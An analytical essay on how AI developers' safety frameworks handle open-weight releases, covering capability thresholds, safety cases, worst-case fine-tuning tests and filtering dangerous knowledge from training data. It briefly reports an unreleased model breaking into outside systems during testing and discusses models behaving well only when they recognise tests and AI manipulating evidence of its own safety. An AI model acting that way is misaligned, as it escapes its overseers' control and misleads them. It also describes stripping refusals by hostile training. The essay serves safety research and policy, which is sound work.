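Before widening access to a model, a developer needs a standard for judging whether the evidence of safety is good enough. Several AI companies have published frameworks that set one. Each framework lists abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company has to put particular safeguards in place before going further.

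One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, exempt trusted users from them, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, investigate misuse and protect the weights from theft. Anthropic would lose nearly all of these safeguards if it published the weights.

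### How four companies treat open weights

| Company | What a model past a threshold needs | How the company treats open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers, access controls, fast detection of misuse, protection against theft | No separate rule among its thresholds and planned safeguards |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before deployment at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | Ordinary thresholds; for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also tested versions it had trained for misuse |
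| Google | An acceptable remaining risk, plus a safety case at critical levels | May accept weaker protection of the weights if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |
| Meta | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | Same thresholds, but harder tests and stronger assumed attackers |

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most specific rule. For hacking, Meta starts with simple exercises and measures how often the model solves each one within ten tries. If the model stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Meta tests the model with suitable tools before a hosted release, and before an open release it also trains the model further to raise its score. A model that scored 65% with tools and 80% after the extra training would pass for hosted use, but Meta would provisionally rate it as high-risk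 for open release and hold it back until harder tests were complete.

Meta also has to update its published risk report when a model moves from closed to open release. This timing is sensible because a safety argument that relied on hosting would fail at that point. Meta has already had reason to apply these rules. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes its plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Verdict reports that Meta says it assessed another model, Muse Glimmer, for open release across all relevant risk categories. Meta measured Muse Glimmer's speed on MacBooks and a consumer graphics card, so it evidently expects people to run the model where it cannot monitor them.

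Meta is less specific about what makes a safeguard good enough for open weights. As an illustration, it would accept a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in a test of dangerous biology, and at least 40% when testers try to get around its refusals. Those figures are weak evidence of what the model would do after someone had trained the refusals away. Meta says it will take attackers who do this into account, but gives no example of a passing score against them.

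Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) normally calls for strong protection against theft of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". Google can waive the recommended protection for open weights if it judges that releasing them would do more good than harm, but it must still reduce the risk from misuse to an acceptable level. Its examples of how to do so are safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, finding and patching jailbreaks, verifying users' identities, and paying for reports of flaws. Of these, only safety training is part of the weights, and Google notes that people who have the weights may be able to remove it.

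In September 2026, OpenAI judged for the first time that a model had reached the Critical level of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. It concluded that the model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, if given the right tools and access (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the ways it manages such models: alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. Blocking and monitoring would not carry over to a downloaded copy. The framework may also change. In August, after an unreleased model had got into outside systems during testing, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*,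 2026).

Companies have paid less attention to models whose weights stay secret but which run where the developer can't see them. Meta classifies deployments by who receives the model, so a vetted customer with an air-gapped copy would count as a "limited deployment", just like one whose requests pass through Meta's servers. Google says that small or private deployments may carry much less risk. That is reasonable insofar as they have fewer users, but Google may be unable to learn of misuse in a private deployment. Anthropic recommends that developers argue against two routes to catastrophe, the use of their products and the theft of their weights. It does not set a different standard for products it can't observe, although it told a court that it can't see its own model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

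The frameworks have also come to rely more on safeguards. Until April 2026, Meta's rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release"; the rule is now to deploy it with mitigations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It would still delay a highly capable model for safety reasons if it had a clear lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because less careful companies may overtake one that pauses alone. But many of the safeguards that now replace holding back a model require the developer to keep control of deployed copies, which holding it back does not.

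### The Concordia AI and Z.AI audit

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, which examines this problem. It is a companion to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory issued in July. Tse and colleagues go through each stage of Framework 2.0, from identifying risks to governing them, mark the measures that assume the developer keeps control, and propose substitutes.

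| Measure that assumes control | Why it fails for open weights | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | Anyone can download the model | Checks by hosting platforms, or downloads for approved users only |
| Limits on what users can send to the model and what it can return | Users run the model without the developer's interface | Filtered training data, safeguards that resist further training, and an optional guard model |
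| Oversight of where and how people use the model | Use has no central point to observe | Indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and altered versions on public sites |
| Returning to an earlier version | Existing copies stay in use | Harder tests before release and a choice of how widely to release |
| Risk committees inside the developer | They have no authority over the people who alter or host the model | Similar bodies at the companies that do so |

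The first three measures are Framework 2.0's main tools for a model of intermediate risk. The proposed substitute for oversight is much weaker than oversight itself. A developer can study how criminals abuse a hosted model and infer what others do with a downloaded one, but people who choose a local model to avoid being watched may well behave differently.

To decide how much risk is too much, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions together:

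- *Deployment environment* covers where the model runs, for what purpose and under whose oversight. For open weights it could be anything from a hospital with its own safety staff to an unsupervised laptop.
- *Threat source* means whoever or whatever could cause harm. They describe four levels of human user: ordinary people with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's.
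- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without its safeguards, especially any ability whose absence would stop an attack.
- *Societal resilience* is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because companies that make DNA to order screen their orders.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second, so the same model could be acceptable to publish one year and not another. Publishing weights can increase resilience, since defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own systems. Tse and colleagues caution that this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from better models.

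They argue that open weights should have lower capability thresholds than hosted models, so that a less capable model counts as dangerous. A hosted model reaches users with filters, account bans and trained refusals, so its developer can assess it with those safeguards in place. With open weights, the developer has to consider the most a well-resourced group could get out of the model by training it further. Users at the four levels also help one another. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

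A lower threshold and Meta's harder test both allow for the same danger, so a developer that used both could count part of it twice. Suppose the threshold for a hosted model is a score of 60, and a new model scores 40 as released and 55 after hostile training. Under Meta's method, the developer compares 55 with 60 and passes the model. Under Tse and colleagues' method, the developer compares 40 with a lower threshold, perhaps 45, and also passes it. If the developer compared 55 with 45, it would hold the model back, partly because both numbers allow for hostile training. Even with Meta's test, some reduction in the threshold would be justified, because testing a retrained model does not account for the developer's inability to ban accounts or the wider range of people with access.

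After this analysis, the developer places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even when others have trained the model for malicious use. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, so the developer restricts the release or proceeds in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release until it reassesses the model.

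The difference between hosted and open models matters mostly in the yellow zone. A developer can offer a yellow-zone model to the public through its own servers, with filters and identity checks. It cannot publish the weights with equivalent safeguards, so in practice a yellow-zone rating is mostly a reason to keep hosting the model or to limit who can download it.

If the developer publishes the weights later, something besides the passage of time has to have changed. The risk may have fallen because software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find, or early tests may have shown that the model is less dangerous than the developer feared. Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable form of release, but they don't say which zone the model was in or why Z.AI moved it from restricted access to publication.

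They also recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, and give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. This is defensible, since nobody has good measurements of resilience or the number of attackers. But it leaves a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it wants, and an outsider would struggle to show that the developer was wrong.

### An invented case: how much safer the model must be

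A simple calculation gives a sense of how large the difference could be. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a hosted model. The filter stops most of them, and 5% get past it. The provider bans most of the people behind those, and 20% escape a ban for long enough to get the help they want:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 attempts.

If the model's help leads to harm in 1% of the attempts that receive it, the expected number of harmful events is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

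Now suppose the same model runs offline, with no filter or bans, and its trained refusals stop nobody. All 1,000 attempts get its help, so the expected number of harmful events is 1,000 × 1% = 10 a year. To bring that number back to 0.1 a year, the chance that the model's help leads to harm would have to fall from 1% to 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.01%, a hundredfold reduction.

This result assumes that people who get past the safeguards are no more likely than other misusers to succeed in doing harm once they have the model's help. If the 20% comes from a study of all misusers, and not only those who beat the filter, the calculation also assumes that beating the filter and escaping a ban are independent. Neither assumption is very likely to be true, since someone skilled at evading filters is probably also good at escaping bans and carrying out harmful plans.

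| Assumption | Harmful events a year, hosted | Chance of harm that gives equal risk offline | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| People who beat the filter are better at avoiding bans, and 60% of them escape | 0.3 | 0.03% | 33 times |
| The 10 who get through are skilled and have a 10% chance each, while the average for all 1,000 stays at 1% | 1 | 0.1% | 10 times |
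| Without the risk of a ban, people make 2,000 attempts offline | 0.1 | 0.005% | 200 times |

If skilled attackers get past the hosted model's safeguards anyway, the safeguards prevent less harm, so losing them does less harm. Their benefit also depends on what blocked attackers do next. In the original case, the safeguards keep 990 attempts from getting help, which avoids 9.9 harmful events a year. If 594 of those attackers turn to an equally helpful open-weight model, the safeguards keep only 396 attempts from getting help and avoid about 4 events.

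Under its framework, Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it assesses the risk that a release would add. Anthropic also permits such comparisons, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The extra approval is a useful precaution because every developer can point to the others' models to justify its own decision while the total risk keeps rising.

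A model's risk depends partly on which abilities it lacks, so a hundredfold reduction in risk does not correspond to a hundredfold reduction in test score. If the model can't help with one step that attackers need and can't manage otherwise, the chance of harm may fall almost to zero, while a model that is slightly worse at everything may be nearly as dangerous as before. This is a good reason to look for the abilities whose absence holds attackers back, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

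The lower figure would also be hard to demonstrate directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is below 1% would take about 300 independent, realistic trials without a success, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000. No developer is likely to run that many trials with human volunteers, so a case for open release has to depend on more indirect evidence.

### Four arguments for safety

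A developer uses a threshold to decide when it needs a strong argument for safety, called a safety case. The safety case starts with a claim about a specific setting, for example that offering a model to the public will not raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by more than a certain amount. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the model cannot plan an attack alone and that a filter blocks requests for help with one, and supports each with evidence. If one of the smaller claims is false, a reviewer can see whether the main claim still holds.

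*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could build a safety case for advanced AI. The developer defines the setting and the outcomes to avoid, justifies its assumptions about how people will deploy the system, then assesses the system's parts separately and together. It can be easy to overlook that some deployment assumptions depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer assumes that the weights will stay inside the company, every conclusion that relies on this assumption is no longer supported once the weights are published. *Safety Cases* divides the possible arguments into four categories: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

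**Inability** means the model is too weak to cause the unacceptable outcome. The evidence comes mainly from tests before release, so at release the argument needs no monitoring, logging or updating. That makes it the most useful of the four for open weights. It can still fail later, when people give the model new tools or train it further. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to get a warning before a model can reach a critical level between full assessments. For a hosted model, this margin has to last only until the next assessment, when Google can add safeguards. Someone who publishes weights needs a margin that covers whatever tools or training people might add for as long as the model remains in use.

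**Control** relies on limits and supervision rather than the model's good behaviour. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for an agent that an AI company uses internally and that might try to leak sensitive data. A red team (people who play the attacker) builds versions of the model that try to leak data past the company's safeguards in a test environment. The developer must then argue that the red team drew out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

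When a model runs outside the developer's reach, the claim most at risk is that the safeguards work as well in real use as in testing. At an air-gapped site, the customer sets up the permissions and monitors, and could make the kind of mistake that left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet. The customer can make its own control case, with its own tests and local supervision. The developer of an open-weight model can't make one for all its users, because it doesn't know who they are and some will run the model without safeguards.

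**Trustworthiness** means that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm. Good behaviour is a property of the trained model, so an unaltered copy should keep it wherever it runs. But further training can change that behaviour, even if whoever does it means no harm. If a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them, a developer that hosts the model may eventually find signs of this in its logs, while one that publishes the weights would have to rely on others to notice and report it.

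The evidence also has to be stronger if nobody can monitor the model. Meta gives illustrative limits for models that reach certain levels of ability: a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. It treats these as one part of a wider assessment and expects to revise them. Barely meeting both limits would be weak evidence that a model can safely be left unsupervised.

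**Deference** means relying on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. It is meant for systems so advanced that people can no longer assess them well without such help. An adviser could review the evidence before release for any kind of deployment, but it would need logs to keep its advice current. The best way to check whether its predictions deserved trust would be to compare past ones with what models went on to do. Anthropic warns that once AI can do most AI research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety and be able to manipulate that evidence. If an adviser wrongly approved a hosted model, the provider could still correct the decision, but open weights could not be taken back after release.

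For an open-weight model, the best combination of these arguments is usually an inability argument for catastrophic misuse and a trustworthiness argument for accidents. The people most likely to remove the model's good behaviour are those who want to misuse it, so the inability argument should not depend on that behaviour. Most honest users will leave it in place, so it is still useful evidence about the risk of accidents.

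### Safety cases that need continued monitoring

The developer of a hosted model that is already capable enough to be dangerous cannot argue that the model is unable to cause harm, so it has to show that safeguards keep misuse rare. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. The developer has a red team try to evade the safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. It then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many people that effort would deter, and how much extra harm the rest could do with the AI's help. During deployment, the developer keeps the estimate up to date so that it can respond quickly if the safeguards become easier to evade.

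This approach is more realistic than a fixed pass rate, like the 5% in the invented case, because a determined attacker may eventually get past almost any filter, so the risk depends on how many people will keep trying. A developer that releases open weights can still follow much of this approach. It can measure how much work it takes to remove the safeguards from its own copy, update the estimate when someone publishes an easier method, and work out how much the risk has risen. But it can't repair the copies that other people have, so a safety case that depends on a quick response stops being valid the day the weights are released, even if the first estimate was correct.

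*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method mainly for keeping safety cases up to date. It adapts methods from self-driving cars, whose makers also have to keep a safety argument accurate as the product and its surroundings change. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case. When an indicator crosses a limit, software shows which claims are affected, and people review those claims and the decisions that depended on them. The paper demonstrates the approach on a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

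Suppose a developer claims its model can't break into a company network without expert help. One indicator could be the model's success rate in a simulated network with the newest hacking tools, which the developer can measure in its own laboratory no matter where copies of the model are running. Another could be the number of customers who try to use the model for break-ins, which the developer can count only if it hosts the model itself. The maker of a fleet of vehicles has intermittent access, since it can collect indicators whenever the vehicles connect and then send out a correction.

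Companies have since adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced reports on whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. An internal group reviews these reports together with the remaining risk. Google requires a safety case before it externally deploys a model at a critical level, and may revise the case in light of monitoring and incidents after release. Meta plans to develop safety cases for models that could substantially contribute to a loss of control, and to do so before its models have the relevant abilities. Anthropic commits to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models. If it departs from the safeguards in an earlier report, it must track and disclose noteworthy changes.

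These commitments suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. Google's revisions, for example, would draw on much less information if the model were running on other people's computers. Regular reports are still useful for open-weight models, because a developer can admit it misjudged a model and warn its users. Anthropic's schedule may be too slow for a fast-moving threat, though the company also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed.

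There is still little research on the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable. It does describe how established standards ask a developer to begin by defining its system's purpose, operating conditions and boundaries, which is hard for general-purpose models because their abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. With open weights, users can also change the model itself, so the developer can't be sure that people are running the system described in its safety case.

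A dynamic safety case can still affect what the developer does next. Before publishing a model, the developer could choose indicators that it can follow without seeing how people use the model, such as new methods for removing safeguards, the results of repeated laboratory tests and confirmed reports of harm. It could also set a limit for each indicator and say in advance how it will respond if one is crossed, for example by warning users, asking platforms to stop distributing the model, or keeping the next model on its own servers. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to use what they learn after an open release to guide the next generation of models.

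## Measures before release: worst-case testing and safeguards in the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do most of its safety work beforehand. It can test what the model could do if somebody deliberately altered it. It can also try to build safeguards into the weights, where users can't simply switch them off. Neither measure needs monitoring, logging or updating after release.

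Ordinary safety tests examine the model that the developer intends to publish. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how, once the weights are open, people alter the published model and others alter the result, while nobody has to test any of these versions before using them. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider all the versions people might make. They call a worst-case fine-tuning test a necessary step before open release. In this test, the developer removes the model's safeguards by further training and then measures its dangerous abilities.

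Worst-case testing can give a very different result from an ordinary test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a set of questions about creating biological threats. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After hostile training, it scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

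### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this study before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing and collect specialised data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods, which few real attackers could have matched. They tested biology and hacking but left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

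They first trained the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and its score on a general science test stayed about the same. They then tried to make it as skilled as possible in each area.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Specialist tasks, with a web browser | 264 practice challenges, with a terminal and a web browser |
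| Effect | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one in-house test and worse on the other three; about equal on average in four outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on average in the outside tests | Not compared |

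OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its "High" level of danger in both areas. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open-weight models but would not greatly advance it. OpenAI took this conclusion into account when it decided to publish.

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on approaches that were working, problems that aren't specific to hacking. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That may be feasible for someone searching a private copy of open-source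 code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably be caught long before making that many attempts.

The study sets only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training. Many of the scores also have margins of error several points wide. Still, OpenAI used better methods than most attackers had, so the result was good evidence of what those attackers could do with the model that year.

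### Comparing a model with what people can already get

Thinking Machines ran a similar but less demanding test before it published Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It tested the models in-house and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions provided no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to open-weight models already available.

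It gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the results it calls "comparable" were. It also describes training the models to comply, but not training them to be more skilled. The test therefore covers an attacker who removes the models' refusals, but not one who spends a million dollars teaching a model biology.

Both companies relied heavily on *marginal risk*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as how much releasing an open-weight model would raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. It describes a high-level consensus that this is the right way to judge openness. The reasoning is sound within limits, since withholding a model does not protect anyone from an attacker who can download an equally good one.

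But the answer depends on which alternative the developer uses for comparison. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, the best existing open-weight model scores 50, and a hosted model scores 70 with its safeguards off. The new model adds 10 points over the best open-weight model but seems to add nothing over the hosted one. The first comparison is more relevant if the hosted model's safeguards work well, because a criminal would have to get past its filters and avoid a ban, and might get very little of its dangerous ability.

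OpenAI's comparison has a version of this problem. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's performance on biology with that of a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. This version stood in for the most help an attacker could get by evading o3's safeguards. If the safeguards would have kept attackers from getting that much help, the comparison made gpt-oss look safer than it was. But the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models any hostile training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

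A more serious objection, which Tse and colleagues also raise, is that small increments add up over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this. gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 only narrowly in the outside tests, and one developer after another could call a step of that size small.

The models that developers compare themselves with are also improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. The set has 70 tasks, some of them expert-level, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A developer that published an equally capable model in July could truthfully say that the model added little, even though a year earlier it would have been far ahead of anything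 available to download.

Wallace and colleagues recommend assessing absolute risk as well, for instance by checking whether a model has reached a fixed danger level. This matters most when a developer is about to release the most capable open-weight model so far, because an attacker can't yet get the same help by downloading another model.

### How long a test result remains valid

A worst-case test measures what attackers could do with the methods available at the time, but an inability argument for open weights must also allow for later tools and training, and for attackers who may collect better data or spend more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which success rates on hacking tasks rose with larger testing budgets. Casper and colleagues note that small amounts of extra training, or more time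 to reason, have sometimes improved models well beyond their advertised abilities.

People can also alter a model in many ways, including compressing it or merging it with another, but testers have mostly studied further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

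A worst-case test is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If hostile training makes the model dangerous, the developer knows that an attacker could do the same, but if it doesn't, someone with better methods may still succeed later.

The comparison with other models should stay valid longer than the absolute result. If a new tool makes every open-weight model better at hacking, gpt-oss will still rank about where it does now, and most attackers will use the tool with a newer model. But all these models will be more dangerous, including those their developers had found safe enough. Repeating the test as methods improve would at least reveal this.

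*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference in dangerous ability grew with model size. A developer that tests only the smallest model in a family could therefore badly underestimate the effect of removing safeguards from the largest.

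Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found a worst-case fine-tuning test only for gpt-oss. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026) that existing tests, designed largely for hosted models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose a four-part approach called proportional evaluation. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, one met all four parts and most met none. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but others can't use those results to judge the risk.

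### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Hostile training removes refusals so easily partly because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons.

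Their filter works in two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which the researchers had another AI model draw up from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in. About 92% of the documents passed this check, which is very cheap to run.
2. A classifier reads the rest and estimates whether each document is really about dangerous biology or only shares its vocabulary, as a hospital leaflet on infections might. The harmless ones go back into the training data.

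The classifier needed 0.83% as much computation as training the model. But for most of the training text, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, more than 8% of the documents. They used the classifier in one version of the final training stage, where it restored about half of what the blocklist had flagged.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could get 46% of the standard set right by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on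 general knowledge and reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant and withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards that developers add to a finished model.

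One such safeguard is *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the same training did not bring back any of the filtered knowledge. Honest users often adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so they could weaken circuit breaking by accident and make the model more dangerous.

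The filtered models did badly only when they had to rely on what they had learned in training. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they could use it about as well as the other models. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the passage, so the two methods complement each other. However, no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the passage. Cutting the model off from the internet would not solve the problem, because a user can copy scientific papers onto the machine beforehand.

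This weakness is more serious the more the model adds to what a user could learn from the papers alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may not add much, since anyone who can find the right passage can also read it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. A model that knows nothing about a subject may likewise be worse at finding and combining the right papers. If so, filtering would still withhold something useful. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this directly in large models.

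O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the subject, hoping to make the missing facts harder to learn. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the models' scores on the dangerous questions often went up. The researchers suspect even inaccurate biology text helped the models guess.

### Why filtering seemed to fail for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It removed hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general capability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology.

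| Study | What the developers removed | Size of largest model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents flagged for dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training text | 6.9 billion parameters | Much less of the targeted knowledge |
| Wallace and colleagues | About half of several biology datasets, besides other hazardous text | Roughly 120 billion parameters | No substantial effect from halving the data |
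| Rathi and Radford | Individual words and parts of words about medicine | 1.8 billion parameters | Medical ability fell to that of a model trained with far less computation |

The simplest explanation for the difference is that OpenAI left half of the biology data in. Scientific texts repeat one another, so a model trained on half of them still learns most of what they contain. The comparison with o4-mini tests only this halving, so it gives little evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had removed those datasets completely, or about how much its filter for hazardous material achieved.

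Model size may also matter, because a large model could piece together missing facts from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that among small models, filtering became more effective as size increased. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to be bad at medicine but good at the rest of biology.

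Rathi and Radford removed only the medical tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, so they could cut a history book's paragraph on treating cholera and keep the rest. Their largest model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about a 30th. The model trained without the medical tokens scored roughly the same as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

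Their filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which addresses the common worry that a model has to know about a danger to recognise it and refuse.

These results make filtering look more promising than the gpt-oss result does, but Rathi and Radford's largest model was far smaller than gpt-oss, and a medical exam may be a poor test of ability in weapons work. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations or use tools. To settle the question, a leading developer would have to filter a subject thoroughly from a large model's data and publish the results of a test like OpenAI's. Developers mentioned safety-related data selection for six of the ten language models that Casper and colleagues examined, but such accounts seldom give enough detail to show how much was removed or whether it worked.

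### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Biology suits filtering because much of it can't be worked out from first principles. Thinking Machines points out that a model learns many protocols, reagents and experimental results from particular documents. If the developer removes those documents, the model may have no other source for facts such as which conditions keep a certain virus alive. The company considers this an open question, because a model that reasons well enough might fill in some of the gaps.

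Breaking into computers depends much less on isolated facts. A model has to understand how a program works to find a flaw in it, and it needs the same understanding to write or repair the program. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also make the model poor at programming and defense. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which it is still unknown whether filtering can work, because the harmful and beneficial uses are so closely linked.

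The gpt-oss test suggests another problem with these filters. If poor time management and clumsy tool use were holding the model back, ordinary improvements in those skills would also make it better at hacking, even without training on hacking documents. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is consistent with this. It became much better at hacking without a new base model, so much of the gain must have come after the stage at which the filters operate.

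Filtering also does little to change a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered toxic text from the training data were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. It seems easier to keep a model from learning a specialised fact than a general habit, which it can pick up from almost anywhere.

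Removing only a narrow topic may not work well either. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche subject within it. A developer worried about biological weapons could therefore filter out all of virology, which would make the model safer to publish but less useful to a rural clinic that wants to run it offline. Filtering individual tokens reduces this loss of usefulness, as it did for biology in Rathi and Radford's experiment, but the clinic would still lack whatever information the developer considered too dangerous to include.

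### Safeguards meant to survive further training

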